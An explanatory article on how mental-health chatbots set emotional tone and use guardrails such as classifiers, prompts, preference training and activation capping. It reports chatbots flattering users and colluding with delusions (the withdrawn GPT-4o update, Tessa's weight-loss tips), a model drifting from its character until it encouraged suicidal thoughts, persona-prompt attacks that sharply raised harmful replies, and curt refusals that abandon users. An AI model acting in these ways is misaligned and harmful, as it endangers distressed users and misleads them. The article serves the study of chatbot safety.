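# Emotional tone and safety guardrails in mental-health chatbots

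## What are emotional tone and guardrails in a mental-health chatbot?

A mental-health chatbot is a program that converses with people, in text or speech, about their mood, their worries or the symptoms of a psychological condition. The practice goes back to ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes ELIZA as the first chatbot. Mental-health chatbots now include phone apps, experimental treatments and general assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use for support although their developers did not design them for it.

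Emotional tone is how a chatbot's reply sounds (warm, neutral, stern or soothing, for example). A guardrail is any mechanism that checks, blocks, rewrites or redirects replies to prevent harm. A person in distress encounters both in the same few lines of text, and a mistake in either can undo good work in the other, even though they may seem like separate jobs for a writer and a safety engineer.

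### Three kinds of system

The systems differ mainly in who writes the replies. In a scripted app, people write every reply in advance, and the program chooses among them using rules or a decision tree. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) gives the early versions of Woebot and Wysa as examples. A user of such an app might tap "anxious", answer two questions and receive a breathing exercise. The writers can settle both tone and safety by reading through the script before release. Olisaeloka and colleagues say that few studies of the older chatbots measured safety as a primary outcome, mainly because careful writing kept most of the risk manageable. But a script has little to offer when a user brings up something its writers did not foresee.

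Therapy chatbots built on large language models are more flexible but lack that control. A language model learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. Its replies are open-ended, so no clinician can read them all beforehand. The developers of one such chatbot, Therabot, from Dartmouth College in the United States, fine-tuned existing models, which means they trained them further on selected examples. These were expert-curated transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

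Some products mix the two designs. A later, generative version of Woebot looked up answers in the company's library, used a language model to fill gaps in the library, and filtered every response. Users therefore can't reliably tell from a product's name which design they are talking to, and the design can change while the name stays the same. Anvari and Wehbe, in *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, describe Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders that began as a rule-based program and started giving harmful weight-loss tips after generative features were added.

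The remaining kind is general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which were built for tasks such as writing, coding and answering questions. Bernaerts and colleagues point out that nobody has adequately validated them for mental-health support, but people use them for it anyway. Their Belgian survey, run between October 2025 and March 2026, covered people who had used a chatbot for mental-health support. Of these, 70 out of 73 psychology students and 239 out of 276 members of the public chose ChatGPT, and hardly any chose purpose-built products. Both groups were convenience samples, so the proportions can't be generalized to Belgium as a whole, but the students' reasons are plausible: 63% cited constant availability, and 47% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person.

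### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates range from under 3% to about a third of those surveyed, and are higher in some selected groups. The surveys used different samples and questions.

The most reliable figures for US adults come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. One in ten adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The share was 20% among those aged 18 to 29, 13% at ages 30 to 49, 4% at 50 to 64 and 2% at 65 and over.

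Other American surveys have found higher rates. Bernaerts and colleagues cite one in which 24% of adults reported using language models for mental-health support, and another in which 35% reported using AI tools that way at least once a week. The second survey's weekly rate is higher than the first's rate for any use, which suggests that the surveys reached different groups or counted different things. Bernaerts and colleagues also cite a rate of nearly 49% among people with an ongoing psychological condition. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result as a share of only those who already used language models, a narrower group.

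Young people have attracted the most attention. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In an earlier survey with slightly different wording, the same team found 13.1%.

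Two large surveys of how many teenagers use AI for mental-health support differ by a factor of nine. Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had done so in the past year. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found 2.7% among 24,132 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18, who answered between February and May 2025. Their schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the sample was not random. Okechukwu and colleagues suspect that the framing of the question lowered their number. Many surveys ask what people use AI for, whereas theirs asked about mental-health support and listed AI among sources ranging from websites to specialist services. A teenager who complained to ChatGPT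 after a bad day might say yes only to the first kind of question. Age probably contributes too, since more than half of the pupils were in the school stage for ages 11 to 14.

The figure is higher under a broader definition. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily.

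Counting conversations instead of people gives a much smaller share. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, from May 2024 to July 2025, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Both kinds of figure can be right if many people have such conversations occasionally. Among the Belgian students, 68% said they rarely had them and none had them daily.

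Most of these users have also had other help. In the English school sample, 92% of those who had used AI for support had also found support elsewhere, and more than half of the Belgian students were or had been in psychological treatment. But many users keep their chatbot use private. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young users had told no one, and 35 of the 42 Belgian students with experience of treatment had not told their therapist. If a chatbot gives one of these users a bad reply, other people may not find out.

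Users tend to rate the help well, though the ratings depend on the answer choices. In the American youth survey, 92% called the advice helpful, but this included two-thirds of all users who chose "somewhat helpful". Okechukwu and colleagues offered "neither helpful nor unhelpful" as a middle option, and 56% chose "helpful". McBain and colleagues add that high ratings may partly reflect flattery by the chatbot.

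### Tone, content and guardrails

Tone is distinct from the information or advice in a reply. "Please see a doctor this week" and "I'd feel easier if a doctor had a look at this in the next few days; would that be possible?" give nearly the same advice in different tones. Conversely, "That sounds frightening, and you're right to be on your guard" and "That sounds frightening, and I can't tell from here what is going on" are about equally warm, but only the first confirms that there is a threat. Grading replies for warmth alone would miss this difference.

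Tone and content overlap somewhat. Researchers commonly define warmth as the degree to which a reply leads the user to infer good intent, friendliness and trustworthiness, and people infer those things partly from what the reply says. For example, "I believe you" is kind in tone but also makes a factual commitment.

Tone control is everything developers do to set how a chatbot usually sounds. Guardrails stop or change a reply when something might go wrong. In the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, several teams set tone through prompts, which are written instructions that set the model's persona and the subjects it should keep to. Guardrails included filters on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and classifiers, which are smaller models that sort messages by risk, for example by detecting signs of suicidal intent.

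Emotional tone and guardrails affect each other in several ways. For example, developers sometimes use prompts to control both. The developers of ArtTheraCat, an art-therapy chatbot in the review, used prompts to make the model act as a supportive art therapist and to keep it from creating distressing images. Rewording such prompts to make the chatbot friendlier could unintentionally weaken the guardrails.

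Sometimes a guardrail replaces the chatbot's usual tone. In one reviewed system, ChatGPT handled ordinary supportive conversation, but when the software detected talk of suicide or self-harm, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent fixed, rule-based replies that pointed to crisis lines. This is a sensible engineering choice because it keeps the model from improvising a dangerous reply. However, the tone may change abruptly just after the user has disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

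Tone can also affect how well a guardrail detects danger. A classifier can only act on what users type, and people who feel heard may say more. If a chatbot seems cold, users may leave before showing any sign of danger. A filter that looks for dangerous words can also miss a warm reply that agrees with a false belief, because the reply may contain none of those words.

Anvari and Wehbe go further, arguing that designing for kindness and agreement creates a "safety blind spot". They suggest research into interfaces that prioritize identifying crises over simulating compassion. Their position paper offers reasons and cases more than measurements, and its main case, Tessa, supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Generated text had replaced text that people had checked, which is a guardrail failure whether or not the bot was also too agreeable.

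### What therapists mean by alliance, validation, empathy and repair

Psychotherapy has its own vocabulary for these problems, and it is more exact than "warm" and "safe".

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between client and therapist. In 1979, the psychologist Edward Bordin gave it its standard definition, which has three parts: agreement on goals (what the client wants to change), agreement on tasks (what they will do about it), and the bond between them. A client who likes the therapist but cannot see the point of the exercises has a bond without agreement on tasks. Tone affects the bond most directly, so a chatbot can be pleasant to talk to without ever establishing the goal of the conversation.

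Researchers use the term digital therapeutic alliance for a relationship users report with software that resembles the alliance between a client and a human therapist. Bernaerts and colleagues measured it with a six-item questionnaire. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) cite a study in which 18 of 24 people using Woebot and Wysa reported a bond. They also warn of "therapeutic misconception", in which users who feel such a bond overestimate how much care the program can provide. A stronger alliance is associated with better outcomes in human therapy, but this doesn't establish that the same is true for software.

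Validation means telling a person that their feeling makes sense, which does not require agreeing with the belief behind it. If someone on a safe plane thinks it is about to crash, their terror is reasonable given that thought. A therapist can say so and then examine the thought. Chandra and colleagues describe a failure they call "Validation Without Reframe", in which a chatbot keeps reflecting painful feelings back and never offers another way to see the situation or a way to cope with it.

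In the tradition of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, empathy means trying to understand how things seem to the client and regularly checking that understanding with them. A therapist might say, "It sounds as though the worst part is not knowing whom to trust. Have I got that right?" The first sentence is a guess and the second is a check. If the client answers that the worst part is the shame, the therapist has learned something and the client knows that the correction counted. Someone who rates a single chatbot reply for empathy can assess the guess but cannot see what happens after the check.

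Anvari and Wehbe write that empathy in clinical work is more than being "nice" and that therapists use it to confront distorted thinking and help clients change. Rogers, whose method was nondirective, would have put this less forcefully. On either view, a reply that only sounds caring is not what therapists mean by empathy.

A rupture is a strain in the relationship in which the client feels misunderstood, judged or pushed, and either objects or quietly withdraws. Repair means noticing the strain, acknowledging the therapist's own part in it and finding a way to go on. Chandra and colleagues describe rupture with chatbots as a build-up of small failures (a dismissive phrase, a change of subject, a feeling brushed aside) that wears away trust. Repair is harder for a chatbot partly because a user who withdraws has closed the window, while a client who withdraws in a therapist's office is still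 there to talk to.

### One message and three possible replies

Suppose a user writes late at night that they have not slept for three nights and that colleagues are plotting against them. This example involves most of these ideas.

The chatbot cannot tell whether the user's colleagues are really ganging up on them. The belief may be true, a misreading of ordinary office friction, or a symptom of illness. The sleeplessness needs attention in every case. Lack of sleep can make people more suspicious, and several nights without any can accompany mania, psychosis or stimulant use, which are reasons for a medical assessment soon.

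One possible reply agrees: "That's horrible, and you're right not to trust them. People like that plan these things carefully. Start writing down everything they do." This reply takes the fear seriously and sounds like an ally, and the user will probably keep talking. Keeping a record would also be sensible if the workplace bullying were real. But the reply confirms a belief that the chatbot cannot check, and it adds a claim about careful planning that the user never made. It also gives the user a task that will keep them up watching for threats, and it ignores the three nights without sleep. A filter for self-harm language would not catch it. Anvari and Wehbe call this kind of agreement collusion, meaning that the model goes along with a delusional or harmful belief to keep up its supportive character.

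Another reply refers the user elsewhere and stops: "I'm not able to help with this. If you are in crisis, please contact a crisis hotline." This avoids endorsing the user's beliefs and directs them to people who can do things a chatbot cannot. If the user were in immediate danger, a number to call might be the most useful thing to offer. But the user has not mentioned suicide or self-harm, and the reply does not ask about either. It also does not acknowledge the user's fear. Someone who already believes that people are shutting them out may see the refusal as another rejection, and the reply offers no way to repair that impression. A hotline may also be the wrong referral, because someone who has not slept for three nights and feels under threat may need a doctor more than a listener.

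A better reply might be: "It sounds frightening to feel that the people you work with are against you, and three nights without sleep would wear anyone down. I can't tell from here what your colleagues intend. Have you managed any sleep, even an hour? And are you safe right now, or have you had thoughts of hurting yourself or anyone else?" The opening validates the user's fear and exhaustion. The chatbot then truthfully says it can't tell what the colleagues intend, which neither endorses nor disputes the user's belief. Its questions gather what it needs to know before it suggests anything. Chandra and colleagues recommend a similar order, "acknowledge-assess-act", and advise against reassuring a user before assessing the risk.

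These replies differ in more than tone. The agreeing reply would still confirm the plot if it were stern, and a warmer referral would still not ask about the user's sleep or the danger.

The better reply has weaknesses too. It asks an exhausted person several questions at once. "I can't tell from here" may sound like disbelief, and the user may ask whether the chatbot believes them. The next message then has to be kind without endorsing the belief, perhaps by saying that the fear is clearly real but that the chatbot can't know the rest. Most importantly, the reply acknowledges and begins to assess, but it does not act. If the user says that they have not slept at all, the chatbot should urge them to get medical help that day and help them work out how. If they say that they are thinking of hurting someone, it should have a route to emergency help ready and offer it without an abrupt change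 in tone.

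## How do developers set a chatbot's emotional tone?

Developers have several ways to make a chatbot more likely to give one of those three replies than the others. These range from writing the replies themselves, which is the simplest, to changing the numbers inside a language model while it composes a reply. Most products combine several methods, which differ in who can use them and how well the effect lasts through a long conversation.

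### Scripts and system prompts

In a scripted app, writers set the tone line by line, and anyone who can edit the script can change it. The tone stays the same over time because a user's fortieth exchange draws on the same approved lines as the first. But a kind line such as "That sounds really hard" sounds mechanical by the third time, so writers prepare several versions of a line and different branches for different moods.

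The easiest way to set a language model's tone is with a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A prompt might read: "You are a calm, supportive listener. Reflect the person's feeling before suggesting anything. Do not confirm beliefs you cannot check." The prompt changes only the text the model works from, not its weights (the billions of numbers set in training). Any company that builds on another company's model can write one in an afternoon, which helps explain why several of the teams in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues set tone this way.

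Users have a weaker version of the same control. In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a choice of preset personalities, and users can also write their own standing instructions. These settings probably work mostly by adding text to the model's prompt. Users who dislike gushing replies can ask for plainer ones, but someone lonely or manic can also ask for more enthusiasm than is good for them.

A few lines assigning a character to a chatbot can change its safety as well as its tone. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). When they asked the models harmful questions directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the replies were harmful. When a system prompt first told the model to play a character likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%. Those prompts were deliberate attacks, and characters such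 as "eco-extremist" are very different from a "supportive listener".

Prompts are also the least stable of the methods that work on a language model. The instructions stay at the start of a growing conversation, and the model bases each reply on all of the text. If its last thirty replies were effusive, the next one is likely to be effusive too, whatever the instructions say. Repeating the instructions at intervals helps but doesn't remove the influence of the earlier conversation.

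### Fine-tuning on rewritten replies

Developers can adjust a chatbot's tone by fine-tuning the model, which changes its weights. They collect ordinary conversations, have people or another model rewrite the replies in the desired style, and train the model on the results. At each step, the training software compares the model's predicted next word with the word in the rewritten reply and updates the weights slightly to make the rewritten word more probable. After enough examples, the model produces the style without any instruction to do so.

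Fine-tuning requires good examples, such as Therabot's therapy transcripts, and access to either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the company that holds them. Large developers can maintain separate versions of one model for different uses. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) describes a version optimized for everyday chats, while a different version with the same name was still used for coding and office work.

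Training on rewritten examples has a longer-lasting effect than a prompt because it doesn't depend on instructions that get further back as the conversation goes on. But if the examples are all single exchanges, the model gets no practice at staying warm and truthful with someone who has been pressing the same false belief for an hour. Rewriting is also meant to change only the style of the examples, but a phrase added for warmth, such as "I believe you", can change the content too. This is probably part of the reason warmth training can make models less accurate.

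### Training on human preferences

Preference training only requires people to recognize a good reply, whereas fine-tuning on examples requires them to write one. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a score. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

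In plain terms, the training aims for the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

maximise: E[r(x, y)] − β · D(new model, original model)

Here x is the user's message, y is the chatbot's reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. E means the average over many messages and replies. D measures how far the new model's reply probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Without the penalty, the chatbot would tend to produce odd replies that the reward model scores too highly, but a very large β would keep the chatbot from changing much.

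The objective contains no term for truth or for the user's recovery, so these affect training only if the raters' choices reflect them. For example, raters might compare two replies to the sleepless user from the previous section, with 60% preferring the one that agrees about the plot. A standard reward model turns this 60–40 preference into a score difference of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, the best solution to the objective gives the agreeing reply 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it gives that reply about 98% of the time, because a weaker penalty lets the same score difference move the model further from its original behavior. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the exact optimum, but in general a slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency to agree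 in the chatbot.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. A user who has just been told they are right is likely to press thumbs-up, but can't easily judge whether the reply will help them next month.

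Preference training doesn't have to reward agreement. If the raters are clinicians who mark down replies that confirm a delusion, training discourages such replies. Choosing the raters and their instructions is therefore a decision about tone. The company that trains the model makes almost all of these decisions, although researchers can also make them when they train models with public weights.

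### Written specifications

Large developers also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several goals for emotional conversations that the company made more explicit that October. The model should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible delusion or mania, and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

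A specification affects a chatbot's behavior only once it is used in training. Writers of example replies follow it, and raters and grading models use it as a standard. A developer can also train the model on the document directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes training on many varied examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply, along with specific lessons on signs of mental-health problems. For users OpenAI believes are under 18, it also trains the model to refuse romantic roleplay and not to pose as a substitute for real relationships.

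Only the developer can implement a specification, but outsiders can read a public one and object to it. A clinician who thinks "avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs" is too blunt a rule for psychosis can challenge that wording, whereas a reward model is harder to challenge. The specification's effect over a long conversation is only as stable as the training used to implement it.

### Steering a model's activations

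The deepest method works while the model is running. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far. Steering adds something to them:

h' = h + a·v

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and h' is the list after the change. The vector v is a list of the same length that points in a direction associated with some quality, such as warmth. The number a sets the strength of the change. A positive value pushes the model towards the quality, a negative value pushes it away, and zero has no effect.

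To find v, researchers record the model's activations while it shows the quality and again while it doesn't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Lu and colleagues adapted this approach from earlier research by Chen and colleagues, who found that such directions could control character traits. They had three models play 275 characters, from *editor* to *ghost*, and answer 240 questions in each role. For each model, they subtracted the average activations across the characters from the average for its ordinary replies. They call this direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how far the model has moved from its usual helpful behaviour towards playing another character.

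This axis doesn't measure warmth. In Qwen, a separate direction ran roughly from *caregiver*, *counselor* and *empath* to *hacker*, *spy* and *robot*, and Lu and colleagues tentatively labelled it empathetic versus blunt. The corresponding direction in Gemma seemed to separate solitary roles from relational ones. A developer who wanted to control warmth would therefore have to find the right direction separately in each model.

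Steering requires access to the activations, so developers and anyone running a model with public weights can do it, but ordinary ChatGPT users can't. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the software added the vector at every position in the text, so the push doesn't fade as the conversation goes on. But too strong a push damages the output. When they steered Qwen away from its usual character, gave it the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma's replies became mystical and theatrical when the models were pushed to the extreme. A support chatbot that invented a childhood to match the user's might seem very empathetic, even though the shared experience would be false.

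### Drift in emotional conversations

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track the models' character when nobody was steering them. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, philosophical questions about AI, and emotional problems. They ran 100 conversations on each subject, and a person checked whether the transcripts read naturally. The tested models stayed near their usual character in the coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones, with every combination of tested model and simulated user.

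Messages in which users revealed emotional vulnerability were one of the main triggers. The content of the latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the model may move more because a distressed user keeps sending distressed messages than because momentum builds up. If that is right, a practical question might bring the model part of the way back, though each user message also depends on what came before it.

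A chatbot can move away from its usual Assistant character without becoming harmful. The *angel* and *demon* characters were similarly far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Across characters, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52), but that test used questions about topics such as ransomware. The evidence for emotional conversations is limited to a few case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the Assistant character while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

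To limit drift, Lu and colleagues devised a form of steering that acts only when needed, which they call activation capping:

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along the Assistant Axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed, so the cap sets a minimum despite its name. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies that v has a length of one, which simplifies the arithmetic. If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the model is at 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and returns the model to 5.

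On Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to the character-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also mitigated the harmful replies in the suicide conversation. The emotional-intelligence result suggests that holding a model to its usual character need not make it colder. These models are fairly small by late-2026 standards, and they had no system prompt in the drift experiments. Commercial chatbots have had more training for these conversations and may drift less. Lu and colleagues conclude that standard training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character, which would explain why a trained-in tone can still drift.

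### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The best-documented attempt to retrain a general assistant for emotional conversations is OpenAI's 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It combined several of the methods above. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and what good and bad replies look like. The guides covered psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships, care or obligations. Outside mental-health experts then reviewed the company's definitions and policies.

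More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners contributed. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and others analysed replies or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages.

One of OpenAI's sample conversations illustrates the target tone. A user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply thanks them for sharing this and acknowledges their fear, but doesn't agree with the belief and says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers grounding exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. The denial is firmer than "I can't tell from here", and that firmness suits a claim about thought theft better than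 one about unpleasant colleagues. The reply is also very long for someone writing "help me help me".

OpenAI measured the change in two main ways. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. A language model also graded replies from the August and October versions of GPT-5 against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these scores as the share of replies that did not break the policies.

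| Area | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 0.273 to 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 0.507 to 0.976 |
| Self-harm: intent | 52% (630 replies, all self-harm) | 0.874 to 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | as above | 0.805 to 0.890 |

OpenAI also estimated that, in ordinary use, replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% for the first and last areas and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It estimated that the new model was over 95% reliable in another set of difficult long conversations.

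### What deliberately hard tests can show

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the jump from 0.273 to 0.926 doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling nearly three-quarters of conversations about mental health. Selecting hard cases gave OpenAI enough of them to compare two models. It estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain roughly one.

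The results are good evidence that the new model handles many known failures better. But testing on cases that an old model failed exaggerates progress somewhat, because a new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would still do better on those cases. And because OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to track results, a high score mainly shows that the model behaves as OpenAI specified.

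Clinicians have to judge whether the target behaviour was the right one, and their ratings were less favourable than the grading model's. The 39% to 52% reductions in undesirable replies that they found can't be compared directly with the automated scores, because the two evaluations used different older models as baselines. OpenAI also reports that pairs of expert judgements on whether a reply was desirable matched only 71% to 77% of the time, when coin-flipping would produce about 50%. A score of 0.976 is therefore more precise than the level of agreement among clinicians can support.

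Tests that replay past conversations are more informative about ordinary use. In July 2026, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a roughly representative sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new final reply to each. From these replies, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies. Most of those conversations have nothing to do with mental health, so the rate among people in distress must be higher. The method also replaces only the last reply, so it can't show where the new model would have led the conversation from the start.

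### Scores for models in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had moved to tests in which a simulated user talks with the model over many turns and adapts to its replies. The score is now the share of all the chatbot's messages that comply with policy, whereas earlier tests judged only the final reply. This makes the new figures impossible to compare with those from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August versions of its chat models, gives these scores:

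| Area | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

On this test, the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse on self-harm than the older one, scoring 0.901 compared with 0.967. The drop was statistically significant. OpenAI said it saw no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users and would investigate the discrepancy. Luna, which became the default for non-paying users, scored about the same as Sol.

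A chatbot can also break the rules in a larger share of conversations than of individual messages. If each reply independently had a 1.9% chance of breaking the rules, as Sol's mental-health score would imply, about 17% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one violation. Bad replies probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure, but even one may matter to the person who receives it.

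According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists a further update to those two models in October, so their results may already be out of date.

All of these scores largely leave out emotional tone. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that OpenAI's mental-health measures track only whether the model violated policy. A reply can follow every rule and still sound preachy or cold, and users' complaints about GPT-5.2 were largely about tone.

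## How do guardrails detect danger and change a reply?

Training makes harmful replies rarer but can't rule them out, so many developers also run guardrails as separate software around the model. A company can add this software to a model it didn't train, and can update the software without retraining the model.

### One message through the pipeline

Suppose the sleepless user from the first section answers the chatbot's questions: "No sleep. I can't keep doing this. They'd all be happier if I wasn't around." The message doesn't mention suicide or a method, but a clinician would want to ask about both.

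The message first goes to a risk classifier, which scores it for danger. If the score is above the developer's chosen threshold, the software treats the message as a possible crisis. A classifier that reads only the latest message might take "I can't keep doing this" for a complaint about work, so better designs also feed in the earlier conversation.

Fast classifiers make many mistakes, so some products use a slower model to check their alarms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI. A fast classifier flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a language model then tries to filter out the false alarms. If the second model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person, and monitors the chatbot's replies more strictly for up to five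 turns. The chatbot can keep talking normally under the banner, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago can get both the resources and an ordinary reply.

The safety software may then let the model reply as usual, add instructions to the model's prompt, or bypass the model and send a prewritten message. For the sleepless user, the added instructions might be to acknowledge the exhaustion, ask directly about suicidal thoughts and offer a crisis line.

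Some systems then check the finished reply. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a generative version of Woebot in which several classifiers checked each reply for hateful language, sexual violence and self-harm before the user saw it. The developers had tested the system on up to 42 invented user personas and found no violations of their criteria. The trial with real people still produced four undesired replies, including one that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm occurred.

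Finally, the software can send the reply unchanged, add a referral to it, replace it or alert a person. SonderMind (2026), a mental-health company, uses three levels: no issue, show resources and continue, or a "static block" for high-risk situations. The chatbot Clare R deliberately flags too much, sends the flagged content to human reviewers and can stop the user from continuing in the app. In the Therabot trial, clinicians supervised every reply and stepped in thirteen times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this at scale, and they found no reports of human monitoring for most of the other systems they reviewed.

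Commercial products often fall short of the best of these designs. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) scored the crisis features of AI mental-health apps out of 65. The average was 24.9, and the best app, Wysa, scored 40.3. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports on the first independent safety review of OpenAI's health product, published in February 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai found that the product's suicide-crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when users described specific plans for self-harm.

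### How well classifiers detect danger

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of dangerous messages that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of safe messages that it doesn't flag, and the safe messages it does flag are false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but causes more false alarms, so it's hard to judge a classifier by either number alone.

General safety classifiers look for sensitive topics, which come up constantly in conversations about mental health. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialized classifier that the health company Sword Health built for this reason. The classifier sorts users' messages into safe, risk of self-harm, and risk of harm to others. The safe category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work". The classifier separates the two kinds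 of risk because clinicians handle them differently. Suicide risk calls for assessment and a safety plan, while a credible threat to someone else may create a legal duty to protect that person.

To test the classifier, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of their messages. Only 3.7% were unsafe. The table shows how many safe messages each classifier flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe ones.

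| Classifier | False alarms at 90% sensitivity | False alarms at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 82.2% | 93.1% |

If both models were set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages in this set, about 53% of the larger MindGuard model's alarms would be correct, compared with about 34% for the better Llama Guard model. But only about 42 of the 1,134 messages (3.7%) were unsafe, so a few different cases could change the order of the top models.

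Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether the classifier improved a chatbot's behaviour. Simulated patients began with everyday stress and then introduced a crisis. One model ignored the crisis in 25.1% of these conversations without a classifier, and in 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard model. GLM-4.6, the language model that graded the results, had also simulated the patients and labelled the messages in MindGuard's training data. The classifier may therefore have learned GLM-4.6's criteria for a crisis in addition to the psychologists'.

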